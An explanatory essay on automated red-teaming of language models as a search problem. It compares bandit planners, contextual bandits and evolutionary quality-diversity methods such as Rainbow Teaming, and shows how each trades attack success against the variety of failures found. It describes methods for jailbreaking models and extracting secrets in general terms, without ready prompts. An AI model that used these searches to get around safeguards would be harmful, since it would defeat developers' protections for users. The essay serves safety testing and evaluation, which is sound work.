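# Adaptive search in automated red-teaming and what it overlooks

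## Automated red-teaming as a search problem

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find out how it fails. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests. They also train them to ignore instructions that outsiders have planted in the web pages or files a model reads when it works as an agent. A red team looks for inputs that defeat this training. People used to write nearly all such inputs by hand, which is expensive and limits the tests to what those people think of.

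Automated red-teaming uses a program to look for a model's failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for another, and large developers now do this at scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs, then used to harden its model GPT-5.6. Automated systems can also need far fewer requests than people. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), Anthropic's automated system Anvil found its first substantial information leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

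No program can try every possible attack. *AutoPI* (2026), a system for testing agents against planted instructions, works from a list of 132 attack techniques. For each test scenario, trying every technique once takes 132 attempts, every pair 8,646, every triple 374,660, and every set of six more than six billion, even without varying the wording. Red-teaming is therefore a search problem, because the program has to choose which attacks to try. An adaptive search bases that choice on the results so far.

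### One pass of the loop

The target is the language model under test. The attacker is the program or model that proposes inputs meant to make the target fail. An objective is one forbidden request that the attacker tries to get the target to fulfil. The judge is the classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. The query budget is the maximum number of times the search may call the target.

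*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) finds the same iterative loop behind most adaptive attacks. Suppose the objective is to make a chatbot reveal a password it was instructed to keep secret, and the budget is 500 queries. The attacker proposes a message, and the program sends it to the target, which uses up one query. The judge scores the reply, often with just a 1 if the chatbot reveals the password or a 0 if it refuses. The search then updates whatever it uses to produce the next message, and the loop repeats with 499 queries left.

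The main types of method differ in what they update. A bandit method updates its estimates of how well each known attack works, an evolutionary method updates a collection of attacks that it varies to make new ones, a gradient method edits the text of the attack, and a reinforcement learning method updates the weights of the attacker model.

The details of the loop vary with the target. An agent can fail through its actions as well as its text, so in *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) the judge examines the agent's full sequence of messages and actions and the final state of its environment. The update can also be delayed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) orders a fixed library of attacks when only the first K can be tried. Its adaptive schedulers set the order for each forbidden request before starting on it, so the results change the order only for later requests.

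Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker succeeded more often when it could read the target's response to each attack before writing the next. They compared these sequential attacks with independent ones, using the same number of queries for both, and the sequential attacks did especially well as the number of queries grew.

The search relies only on the verdicts of the judge, which is itself a fallible model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the ideal standard it stands in for, which is roughly how an expert would rule after applying the developer's policy to the response. If the judge mistakes an odd reply for a successful attack, the search will produce more replies like it, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

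Every search must also divide its queries between exploitation, which means using attacks already known to work well, and exploration, which means trying attacks whose success is uncertain to learn how well they work. *RedTWIZ* (2025), a system built for attackers with a limited number of interactions, describes its planning problem in these terms.

A search that maximizes successes has a reason to keep using an attack that already works. Suppose 90 queries remain and one known attack works a third of the time. Pure exploitation, which spends every query on that attack, yields about 30 successes. Spending 30 of the queries on three untried attacks gives up about ten of those successes, which the search recovers only if one of the new attacks works clearly better than the old one. A new attack that works equally well by exposing a completely different weakness adds nothing to the count, though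 it may be the most useful result for the people who have to repair the target.

### What the search can see

How much a search learns from each query depends on its access to the target. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels.

An attacker with access to the target's weights (white-box access) can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the target's output. It can use them to choose a promising direction for the next edit, while attackers without this access have to guess.

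An attacker with access to output probabilities can see how likely the target was to produce each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but cannot see the target's internals. These probabilities show which failed attacks came close to working. Two attacks may both end in refusal, but if one of them raised the probability of a compliant first word from one in a million to one in ten, a search can build on that one.

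If the attacker can see only the text of the model's replies, ten refusals in a row may look identical and give the search little information beyond the fact that ten attempts failed.

The names for these levels vary between papers. Nasr and colleagues class output probabilities as black-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes them as "grey-box", along with partial views of a model's internals. Outside testers mostly have neither. Charnock and colleagues report that companies often restrict external evaluators to querying the model and reading its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Developers can give their own attackers more access. OpenAI's GPT-Red has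 a limited number of queries to the target, but it often sees token probabilities as well as outputs.

### Breaking a target and mapping its failures

The same loop can serve two aims, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One aim is to prove that a target can be broken, which takes only one reliable attack. With this aim, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. They gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence held, not how much effort it took to break. Such a test is conclusive only when the attack works because, as they note, an evaluation can at best fail to show that a defence is broken.

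The other aim is to list the different ways a target fails. For this aim, the hundredth success may be worthless if it repeats the first. The search explores the failure space, which is the set of all inputs on which the target would fail, whether or not anyone has found them. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sort them into failure types, groups of failures that they treat as one weakness under a stated rule. The same attacks might yield five types under a coarse rule and five hundred under a fine one.

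In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave five search methods 15,000 queries each against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and scored the severity of each response from 0 to 1. They also sorted the prompts into a grid of 625 cells according to how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority it claims. All five methods reached the maximum severity of 1, so they did equally well at showing that the model could be broken. But they differed in how widely they found serious failures (severity above 0.5), with random search finding them in 30 cells and the best method in 370.

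There are reasons to doubt the size of that gap. The winner was an evolutionary method designed to fill this kind of grid, and two properties of a prompt's wording don't describe a weakness in much detail. One of the intermediate results also cannot be right, because Munshi and colleagues credit a gradient method with serious failures in 173 cells but report that it reached only 7.2% of the grid, which is 45 cells. These objections don't affect the tie for the top score, which is enough to show that the worst failure a search finds is a poor guide to how many kinds of failure it has found.

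### Counting successes

The standard score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of objectives, that the judge counts as failures of the target. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) divides successful attacks by attempted attacks, while Wallace and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. If there are ten objectives with twenty attempts at each, and exactly one attempt succeeds per objective, the first method gives 10 out of 200, or 5%, and the second gives 100%.

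Counting by objective also makes the result depend on the budget. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a forbidden response on one try and not on the next. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) point out in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that if an input produces a forbidden response with probability ρ on each try, the chance of seeing at least one in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. With ρ at 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of success, even if the attacker never changes the input. As expected, they found that success rates on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model, rose with the number of sampled responses on all four benchmarks they used. The boundary of the failure space also becomes a matter of definition, because an input that produces a forbidden response once in a hundred tries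 could be counted as inside or outside it.

Under either count, the attack success rate does not measure whether the successes resemble one another. Hajra and colleagues raise a related problem, arguing that searches over prompts in general offer no systematic guarantee of covering the possible failures.

### Measuring how alike attacks are

Researchers commonly use sentence embeddings to measure how similar attacks are. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network called a sentence encoder computes from a text. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the encoder is trained so that texts with similar meanings tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus that cosine, and the mean pairwise cosine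 distance of a set of attacks is the average over all pairs in the set.

For example, suppose attacks A, B and C have the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Each embedding has length 1, so the cosine of two attacks is the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is 0.8 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C. Subtracting each cosine from 1 gives distances of 0.2, 1 and 0.4, with a mean of about 0.53. If C is replaced with a light rewording of A at (0.96, 0.28), the distance between A and B is still 0.2, but the rewording is only 0.04 from A and 0.064 from B, so the mean drops to about 0.10.

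Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses this measure to track an attacker throughout its training. Tava counts two attacks as near-duplicates when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95, so A and its rewording, at 0.96, would qualify. Tava averages only over attacks that share an objective, since an attacker could otherwise look varied just because its objectives cover different subjects.

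The mean distance can hide repetition. A set of fifty copies of A and fifty copies of C contains only two distinct attacks, but just over half of its pairs lie at distance 1, so its mean is 0.51, almost the same as for the three different attacks above. Distance between embeddings may also fail to capture the relevant differences. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that pursuing greater distance does not necessarily produce attacks that differ in style or risk category.

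### The first experiment and its favourite word

Work from 2022 already showed a trade-off between the variety of attacks and their success rate. Perez and colleagues, then at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to write the attacks, and a smaller version of it, retrained to recognise offensive language, to judge the replies. In the simplest setup, they gave the attacker a one-line prompt asking for a list of questions and had it generate half a million. The chatbot answered 3.7% of them offensively, for a total of 18,444 failures. When the researchers grouped these failures into 100 clusters by wording, they found several distinct weaknesses, such as a tendency to go along with questions that rest on an unethical premise.

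Perez and colleagues then tried to raise the rate of offensive replies. Showing the attacker some of its earlier successes as examples produced more offensive replies with little loss of variety, which they measured by how many words the questions shared. Retraining the attacker on its successes produced about as many offensive replies, but the questions were less varied. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, raised the rate most. In its most successful setting, the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible" because it was repeating one hypothetical question that worked. The researchers had expected something like this and included a penalty for drifting too far from the attacker's starting point. A stronger penalty preserved more variety but led to fewer offensive replies.

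Questions written by paid human testers fell at another point on this trade-off and differed in content from the automated ones. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies in the automated tests, 37 never appeared in the human testers' data. But the human testers asked offensive questions more often. These made up 36% of their questions, compared with 2.3% of those from the simple prompt and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning.

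Perez and colleagues warned that their method could miss failures, because the attacker's biases limit what it asks and the judge's biases can hide failures even when the attacker asks the right question. This problem gets worse when the attacker, target and judge are all derived from the same model. Better judges and larger budgets would help with part of this, but the attacker that settled on "invisible" was doing exactly what it was rewarded for. It remains unclear which failures a search will never try if it is rewarded only for success.

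## Bandit methods for choosing among known attacks

The simplest adaptive search only chooses which attack to try next from a list that people or other programs have already produced. This is the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn the rates only by playing.

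### Arms, rewards and regret

Each option is an arm, and trying it once is a pull. In red-teaming, an arm can be a fixed text, a general strategy that an attacker model puts into words, or a whole attacker model. The reward is usually the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. A pull reveals only the chosen arm's reward, not the rewards the other arms would have produced on the same query.

Researchers score a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the number of successes it loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If the best arm succeeds with probability μ*, then over T queries

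R(T) = Tμ* − (expected number of successes).

If the best arm works 60% of the time, an algorithm with 45 expected successes in 100 queries has a regret of 15. An algorithm counts as good if its regret grows more slowly than the number of queries, T, because its average loss per query then shrinks towards zero. Like the attack success rate, regret doesn't measure how similar the successes are.

### Rules for choosing an arm

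Epsilon-greedy is the simplest rule that uses feedback. It pulls the arm with the best record so far with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise pulls one at random.

The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, gives every arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest. In the form that *RedTWIZ* uses, the score of arm i is

UCB_i = μ̂_i + c√(ln n / n_i),

where μ̂_i is the arm's success rate so far, n_i is the number of times the search has pulled it, n is the number of pulls of all arms together, and c is a constant that the tester sets. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as an arm collects pulls and creeps up while the search neglects it.

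Suppose arm A has succeeded in 48 of 80 pulls and arm B in 6 of 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, so the search pulls A. With c = 2, the bonuses double, so A scores 1.08 and B scores 1.26, and the search pulls B even though its success rate is half of A's.

Thompson sampling explores through random draws instead of a bonus. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown success rate, and usually starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. From that start, the distribution after s successes and f failures is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which narrows around the observed rate as results come in. For each query, the algorithm draws one number from every arm's distribution, pulls the arm with the highest number and updates that arm's distribution with the result. With the records above, B would have the highest number about 1% of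 the time.

EXP3 makes no assumption that an arm's success rate stays fixed, which suits a target that changes or a list of objectives in no particular order. It gives each of K arms a weight, equal at the start, and repeats four steps:

1. It turns the weights into probabilities and mixes in a small equal share γ for every arm to split.
2. It draws an arm from those probabilities and observes the reward.
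3. It divides the reward by the probability that the arm had of being drawn, so a success on an arm with a 2% chance counts as 50. This makes up for how seldom unlikely arms get a turn.
4. It multiplies the arm's weight by e raised to the power of γ/K times that adjusted reward.

With a suitable γ, EXP3's regret against the best single arm grows no faster than about √(TK ln K), even if an adversary fixes the rewards in advance.

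None of these rules uses information about the current objective. *Greybox fuzzing as a contextual bandits problem* (Patil and Kanade, 2018) defines a contextual bandit as one in which the algorithm first observes a state, and the reward depends on both the state and the chosen arm. The algorithm can therefore learn that one attack suits requests about fraud and another suits requests about weapons. If it also has a numerical description of each arm, a success with one arm raises its estimate for similar arms that it has never pulled. This matters when there are more arms than queries, because plain UCB has to pull every arm once before it can compare them.

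### Where the queries go

*RedTWIZ* came out of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which attacking teams tested coding models that other teams had hardened. Its arms are seven strategies for steering a conversation over several turns. The paper compares four planners in simulation: round-robin (which takes the strategies in turn), epsilon-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling. Each run began with 200 conversations divided equally among the strategies, and the planner then chose the strategy for 200 more.

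Feedback helped most where the strategies' success rates differed most. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, round-robin succeeded in 29% of conversations, epsilon-greedy in 57%, UCB in 65.5% and Thompson sampling in 70.5%. Thompson sampling reached that rate by using one strategy in 198 of its 200 conversations. Against Llama 3.1 8B and Amazon Nova Pro, round-robin already succeeded in 78% and 80% of conversations, and the adaptive planners all succeeded in between 84% and 87.5%.

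The planners concentrated their attempts on a few strategies even where there was little to gain from it. On Llama 3.1 8B, epsilon-greedy spent 147 conversations on one strategy, and Thompson sampling spent 121 on the same one. That strategy had succeeded 85% of the time in the round-robin run, where three others did better. With fewer than 30 tries per strategy, such rankings are mostly noise, so luck may have played a large part in which strategy came to dominate.

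UCB spread its conversations more widely, with at most 57 on any strategy against Llama, and the team chose it for the contest partly for that reason. The choice sacrificed little performance, if any, since UCB's five-point deficit on Claude is about what chance alone produces in samples of 200. Still, UCB used only four of the seven strategies on Claude after the opening phase, one of them only once. In the contest's second tournament, it had 200 conversations with each of five defended models and left two to four strategies unused against each.

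The team also needed a planner to choose which of ten categories of malicious activity each conversation would pursue. UCB gave every category between 8.7% and 11.6% of the conversations, and the team rejected it for this task as too conservative. They preferred epsilon-greedy, which gave one category 24% and another 2%, and succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 85% for UCB. Someone mapping the target's failures might well have chosen UCB because it covered the categories more evenly.

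All of these planners learn from a judge's verdicts. To detect malicious code, the team picked a judge that was right about 88% of the time when it reported a failure, because false alarms would send the planner after weaknesses that did not exist. That judge missed a quarter of the real failures in testing, and the team passed over alternatives that missed fewer than one in ten. This choice is sensible for winning a contest, but it hinders discovery. If the judge cannot detect the failures that an arm produces, the arm appears never to work, and the bandit drops it.

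*Red-Bandit* (Ziaks, Loo and colleagues, 2025) used ten arms that write their own attacks. Each arm is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the open model Mistral-7B write in a particular style. Ziakas and colleagues trained the adapters by reinforcement learning, rewarding prompts that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, so training never queried the target. At test time, a bandit picked the adapter for each attempt.

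On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy succeeded on 36.6% of objectives with one attempt each and 85.6% with ten, while UCB succeeded on 29.8% with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. Across six models, epsilon-greedy led on five with one attempt per objective. With ten attempts, UCB led on three, tied on two and trailed on one. This makes sense because ten varied attempts at the same objective are more likely to include one that works than ten similar attempts are. The absolute figures deserve some caution because any reply without a phrase from a list of refusals counted as a success.

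Ziakas and colleagues also propose using the bandit as a diagnostic tool, arguing that the styles it selects most often show where a model is weak. Their own figures make this doubtful. For three of the four models whose style choices they report, the most-used style differed between epsilon-greedy and UCB. On GPT-4o, epsilon-greedy used one style in 45.8% of attempts, while UCB used it in 7.3%. How often a style is selected therefore depends on the selection rule and chance early results as well as on the target model.

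A separate test on Llama-3.1-8B measured how evenly the attempts were spread across the ten styles, using normalised entropy, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if every attempt uses the same style. Choosing adapters at random gave an entropy of 0.98 and a 55.8% success rate with one attempt. An epsilon-greedy bandit raised success to 58.7% and lowered entropy to 0.67. The results table marks lower entropy as better, which is reasonable if the aim is to commit to whatever works rather than to produce varied attacks.

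Concentration also appears with a much longer list of arms. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) ran bandit algorithms over 70 known attacks on 15 open-weight models. Their plot for one of those models shows EXP3 starting with equal probability on every arm and ending with the probability concentrated on a few effective ones, as a low-regret algorithm is supposed to do.

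A bandit's success rate is a poor guide to how often the target fails in ordinary use. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) use Thompson sampling to choose among categories of risk. They do not treat the resulting failure rate as an estimate of how common failures are in deployment, because the search deliberately returns to weaknesses that have already produced failures.

### Choosing among millions of combinations

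In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) built their arms by combining harmful requests with tactics. They used 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics that earlier researchers had gathered from the internet. Pairing one request with one tactic gives about 672 million possible instructions for the attacker model, and using two tactics gives more than eight trillion.

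There are too many combinations of requests and tactics to try each one even once, so Zymet and colleagues used a contextual bandit, which generalises from one combination to similar ones. In each of 10,000 trials, the program draws 500 combinations at random and describes each request and tactic with ten numbers derived from its sentence embedding. A small neural network uses these numbers to predict how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that prediction is. As in Thompson sampling, the program then draws a score for each combination from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a width set by the uncertainty, and picks the combination with the highest score. The attacker model writes an attack from that combination's instruction, and the program updates the network's weights after the judge's verdict.

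If the attack succeeds, the program never uses that exact combination again, so the bandit can benefit from the success only by finding similar combinations.

One setting controls how wide the bell curves are. Zymet and colleagues compared an exploratory bandit with wide curves, which they call subtle, an aggressive one with narrow curves, and purely random combination. These are their results on Mistral-7B, with similarity measured by the cosine between sentence embeddings:

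| | Random | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 10,000 trials | 2,521 | 3,626 | 5,673 |
| Distinct requests among successes | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Distinct tactics among successes | 2,293 | 2,904 | 4,068 |
| Mean similarity of successful attacks | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.336 |

The subtle bandit had more successes than random choice and covered more distinct requests, with no increase in similarity, so learning from feedback does not have to narrow a search. The aggressive bandit had about 2,000 more successes than the subtle one but covered about 400 fewer requests. The incentive to use the aggressive bandit is greater on Llama-3-70B, a harder target, where success rates were 8.8% for random choice, 15.5% for the subtle bandit and 45% for the aggressive one.

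On Mistral-7B, the aggressive bandit's successful attacks also became more alike as it learned. Their mean similarity rose from 0.258 in the first 500 successes to 0.417 by the end, while the subtle bandit's stayed between 0.26 and 0.29. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive bandit's similarity started higher, at 0.340, peaked at 0.373 and fell back to 0.348, so the same climb does not occur on every model.

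Most of the narrowing seems to have been in subject matter. The similarity of the underlying requests more than doubled on Mistral-7B, from 0.147 to 0.332, while the aggressive bandit kept using new tactics. Comparing only attacks that share an objective, as Tava does, would separate these two effects, which the overall averages combine.

### A rare failure on a poor arm

An invented example shows a possible drawback of low regret. Arm A succeeds 60% of the time, arm B 30% and arm C 2%. A and B expose the same weakness in the target, and C exposes a different one. The budget is 10,000 queries.

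In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how often a good algorithm has to pull a poor arm. Any algorithm that does well on every possible set of arms must, in the long run, pull an arm with success rate p at least about

ln T / D(p, p*) times, where D(p, p*) = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

and p* is the success rate of the best arm. D measures how quickly the results of pulling the poor arm rule out the possibility that it is as good as the best one. The most efficient algorithms, including Thompson sampling, match this rate.

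For arm C, D(0.02, 0.6) is about 0.81. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.21, by 0.81 gives C about 11 pulls. The chance that all 11 fail is 0.98 to the power of 11, or about 80%. A theoretically optimal algorithm would most likely finish with nearly 6,000 successes and no sign that the target has a second weakness.

The Lai–Robbins rate describes the limit as the number of queries approaches infinity, so it does not predict what happens in a particular run of 10,000. Practical rules often explore more than this rate implies in runs of that length. The table compares the optimal rate with rough calculations for three other rules, assuming that epsilon-greedy identifies A as the best arm almost at once.

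| Rule | Pulls of C | Chance of never seeing C's failure | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins rate | 11 | 80% | 5,980 |
| UCB with c = 2 | 89 | 17% | 5,860 |
| Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 | 333 | 0.1% | 5,710 |
| Equal allocation | 3,333 | practically 0 | 3,070 |

Equal allocation would find C's failure about 67 times, but with roughly half as many successes overall. Regret rises with each row down the table, as does the chance of finding the second weakness. Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε finds the failure here through its random pulls. Those pulls never stop, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to T, which makes it a poor algorithm by the usual standard.

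In this example, pulling C 149 times would give a 95% chance of seeing its failure and would reduce the optimal algorithm's 5,980 successes by only about 80. But the reward gives the algorithm no incentive to make these pulls, and testing every arm this thoroughly takes more queries as the number of arms grows. With 70 arms, as in the experiments of Shukla and colleagues, 149 pulls of each would take 10,430 queries, more than the whole budget. Epsilon-greedy would do little better, since its random pulls would reach each arm only about 14 times and miss a 2% failure three times out of four.

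Low regret and broad discovery are therefore different goals, and an algorithm can do very well at one while failing at the other. A bandit also never finds an attack outside its arms, however it allocates queries. If C were not on the list, every rule in the table would be certain to miss C's failure.

### Adding arms and changing the reward

The list of arms does not have to stay fixed. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* uses a fixed library, but only to limit its scope. In *Red-Bandit*, adding a style requires one more adapter but no retraining of the others, and Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the arms could even be whole red-teaming methods or human testers. Shukla and colleagues note that bandit algorithms already exist for sets of arms that change over time.

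An arm that generates text also covers more than one attack, since each pull of an adapter can produce a new prompt. The bandit cannot change what the adapter is able to write, so the search is limited to what the generators can produce rather than to a fixed list of texts.

A bandit can also combine tactics from the list. On Llama-3.3-70B, Zymet and colleagues gave the aggressive bandit three tactics per instruction instead of one. Successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of distinct requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725. Combining tactics can produce attacks that nobody wrote down, but not attacks that need a tactic missing from the list. Zymet and colleagues concede this limit when they praise rival systems that can learn tactics from scratch.

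Adding more arms doesn't solve the problem of arm C, however, and may make it worse by spreading exploration thinner. One remedy is to require a minimum level of coverage. Zhang and colleagues' system visits every risk category before it starts to pursue weaknesses, and a separate rule varies the setting, language and format of later tests. This guarantees that every category is tested, but the search can still miss a failure that turns up once in fifty tries, because a single visit has only a 2% chance of triggering it.

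The more direct remedy is to change the reward so that a success counts only the first time its failure type appears. A and B share a type, so only the first success from either one counts. Their average rewards then fall towards zero, the uncertainty bonus dominates UCB's formula, and the search divides its pulls almost evenly among the three arms. C should produce its first success after about 50 of its own pulls, or roughly 150 queries in all.

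Fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash, offers a precedent. Patil and Kanade modified a popular fuzzer called AFL, which keeps an altered input if it reaches a branch of the program's code that no earlier input had reached, or runs a known branch a markedly different number of times. They used a contextual bandit to decide how many random alterations each input should get, and based its reward on how many of the resulting inputs showed such new behaviour, whether or not the program crashed.

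The idea carries over to language models, but with two difficulties. The usual guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling assume that each arm's success rate stays the same, which is false when a discovery is rewarded only the first time. EXP3 allows for changing rewards, but its guarantee is relative to always playing the best single arm, which is a poor strategy under the same reward rule.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as new. A fuzzer can count branches because the program's code defines them, but failure types depend on how the tester groups failures. Designers of quality-diversity archives make a similar choice when they pick the descriptors used to sort attacks. A statistical estimate of how many failure types remain unseen would also depend on the tester's grouping rule. If that rule grouped failures only by risk category, and C's failure fell in the same category as A's,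 the bandit would find the second weakness but record it as a repeat.

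## Evolutionary methods for varying attacks

An evolutionary search makes new attacks by altering old ones, keeping the versions that work, and altering those again, whereas a bandit can only choose among the attacks it has. The variety of the results depends heavily on the rule for choosing which attacks to keep.

### Selection, mutation and crossover

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, called individuals, and gives each one a score, called its fitness. In red-teaming the individuals are usually prompts, and fitness is the judge's rating of the target's response. The algorithm selects parents, generally favouring those with high fitness. Mutation alters one parent to make a child, and crossover combines parts of two or more. The algorithm then scores the children and selects which individuals to keep.

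When the individuals are lists of numbers, mutation can be as simple as adding random noise. Random changes to the letters of a prompt would mostly produce nonsense, so recent methods use a language model to rewrite prompts. For mutation, the model receives one prompt and an instruction, such as rephrasing it or changing its topic. For crossover, it receives two prompts and writes one that combines elements of both. In their 625-cell experiment, Munshi and colleagues made half their mutations by shifting how indirect or authoritative a prompt was. They split the other half equally among five operations, including paraphrasing, swapping names and nouns, and crossover.

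GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, both from 2023, were early examples of evolutionary methods. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) describes GPTFuzzer as mutating jailbreak templates, reusable prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. AutoDAN used a genetic algorithm to refine human-written prompts while keeping them fluent. It looked for a single best solution rather than a varied set.

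Shelar and Desell warn that selection by a single score can concentrate a search on the descendants of one prompt. Suppose a population has 100 prompts. In each round, the program keeps the 50 with the highest scores and replaces the population with two variants of each. If one prompt scores even slightly higher than the rest and its descendants inherit the advantage, that family doubles every round, because selection depends only on rank. It has 64 members after six rounds and fills all 100 places after seven. The other 99 families have then died out, including any that exposed a different weakness.

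Equal scores would only slow this down. If the program picked parents at random, all 100 prompts would still descend from a single ancestor after about 200 rounds on average. A search meant to stay varied therefore needs a rule that protects variety.

### A grid with one winner per cell

In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune proposed such a rule in an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The tester chooses descriptors, which are labelled properties of a solution, and divides each into categories or intervals. Each combination of these is a cell in a grid. A cell stores only the best solution found so far with its combination. That solution is called the cell's elite, and the stored collection is called the archive.

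In each iteration, MAP-Elites picks an elite at random, alters it, and measures the fitness and descriptors of the result. The new solution takes the matching cell if the cell is empty or its occupant has lower fitness. Solutions in different cells never compete, so a slightly better prompt cannot replace the whole population. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm, meaning that it searches for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another.

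Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, applied MAP-Elites to attacks on language models. Their main grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as slang, for a total of 100 cells. A language model writes the first prompts from the list of risk categories and rewrites them in the different styles. Each iteration then has six steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, with every prompt equally likely.
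2. It picks a different cell as the child's destination. It favours cells whose current prompts look weak according to Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe responses.
3. A language model, Llama 2 70B, rewrites the parent twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its style.
4. A filter discards the child if its wording overlaps too much with the parent's. This removed about 24% of the children.
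5. The target responds to the child. A judge, also based on Llama 2 70B, compares this response with the one that the destination's current prompt produced and decides which is more unsafe. It votes several times, with the order swapped, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first or second.
6. If the child wins, it replaces the current prompt.

The main difference from MAP-Elites is that the program chooses the cell before the rewriting model writes the child. This directs queries to the weak parts of the grid and stops the rewriting model from neglecting whole categories. It also avoids the need to classify each child, which Samvelyan and colleagues point out can be inaccurate. The drawback is that a cell's label records the instruction the rewriting model received, not a measured property of the child. Llama Guard checked the risk category in the final evaluation, but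 nothing checked the style.

Samvelyan and colleagues compare responses in pairs because language models' judgments match people's more often on comparisons than on scores. A score with a fixed maximum also can't measure further improvement once prompts reach that maximum.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the archive successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Success was lower when the search wrote every prompt from scratch or kept each child in its parent's cell. In a separate experiment with trivia questions that the target answers wrongly, reusing earlier questions raised archive coverage (the share of cells filled) from 90% to 97%.

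Moving prompts between cells also lets one family spread across the grid, which the filter in step 4 is meant to limit. Without the filter, success against Llama 2-chat 7B rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' wording overlapped much more. Their self-BLEU, which measures this overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search was reusing very effective prompts in several cells. A grid prevents direct competition between cells, but it does not by itself stop near-copies from winning many of them.

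Samvelyan and colleagues also used the prompts to make the target model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the resulting archives, and tested it on the other three. The success rate of those held-out prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%, but a new search against the retrained model reached 39%. The held-out prompts came from the same kind of search against the same model as the training prompts, so their low success rate greatly understated how many failures a new search could still find.

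Even so, the repair was useful, and developers have adopted the method. Samvelyan (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Rainbow Teaming helped test and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

### More prompts per cell

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps the grid but lets each cell hold many prompts. It also replaces the pairwise comparison with a score, the probability that the judge labels the target's response unsafe. Every new prompt that scores above 0.6 and passes a similarity filter joins its cell without having to beat an old one, so the search can keep adding prompts even when existing ones have the maximum score.

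On Ministral-8B, a small open model, RainbowPlus stored an average of 10,418 prompts in 1,000 iterations, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Between 87% and 89% of its stored prompts succeeded, depending on the dataset that supplied the starting prompts, compared with 54% to 64% for Rainbow Teaming. Part of that gap may come from a weak version of Rainbow Teaming. Dang and colleagues used a rewriting model with 3 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, and their version succeeded only 3% to 14% of the time on another model, Gemma-2-9b. In the original experiments, Rainbow Teaming succeeded more than 90% of the time on every target.

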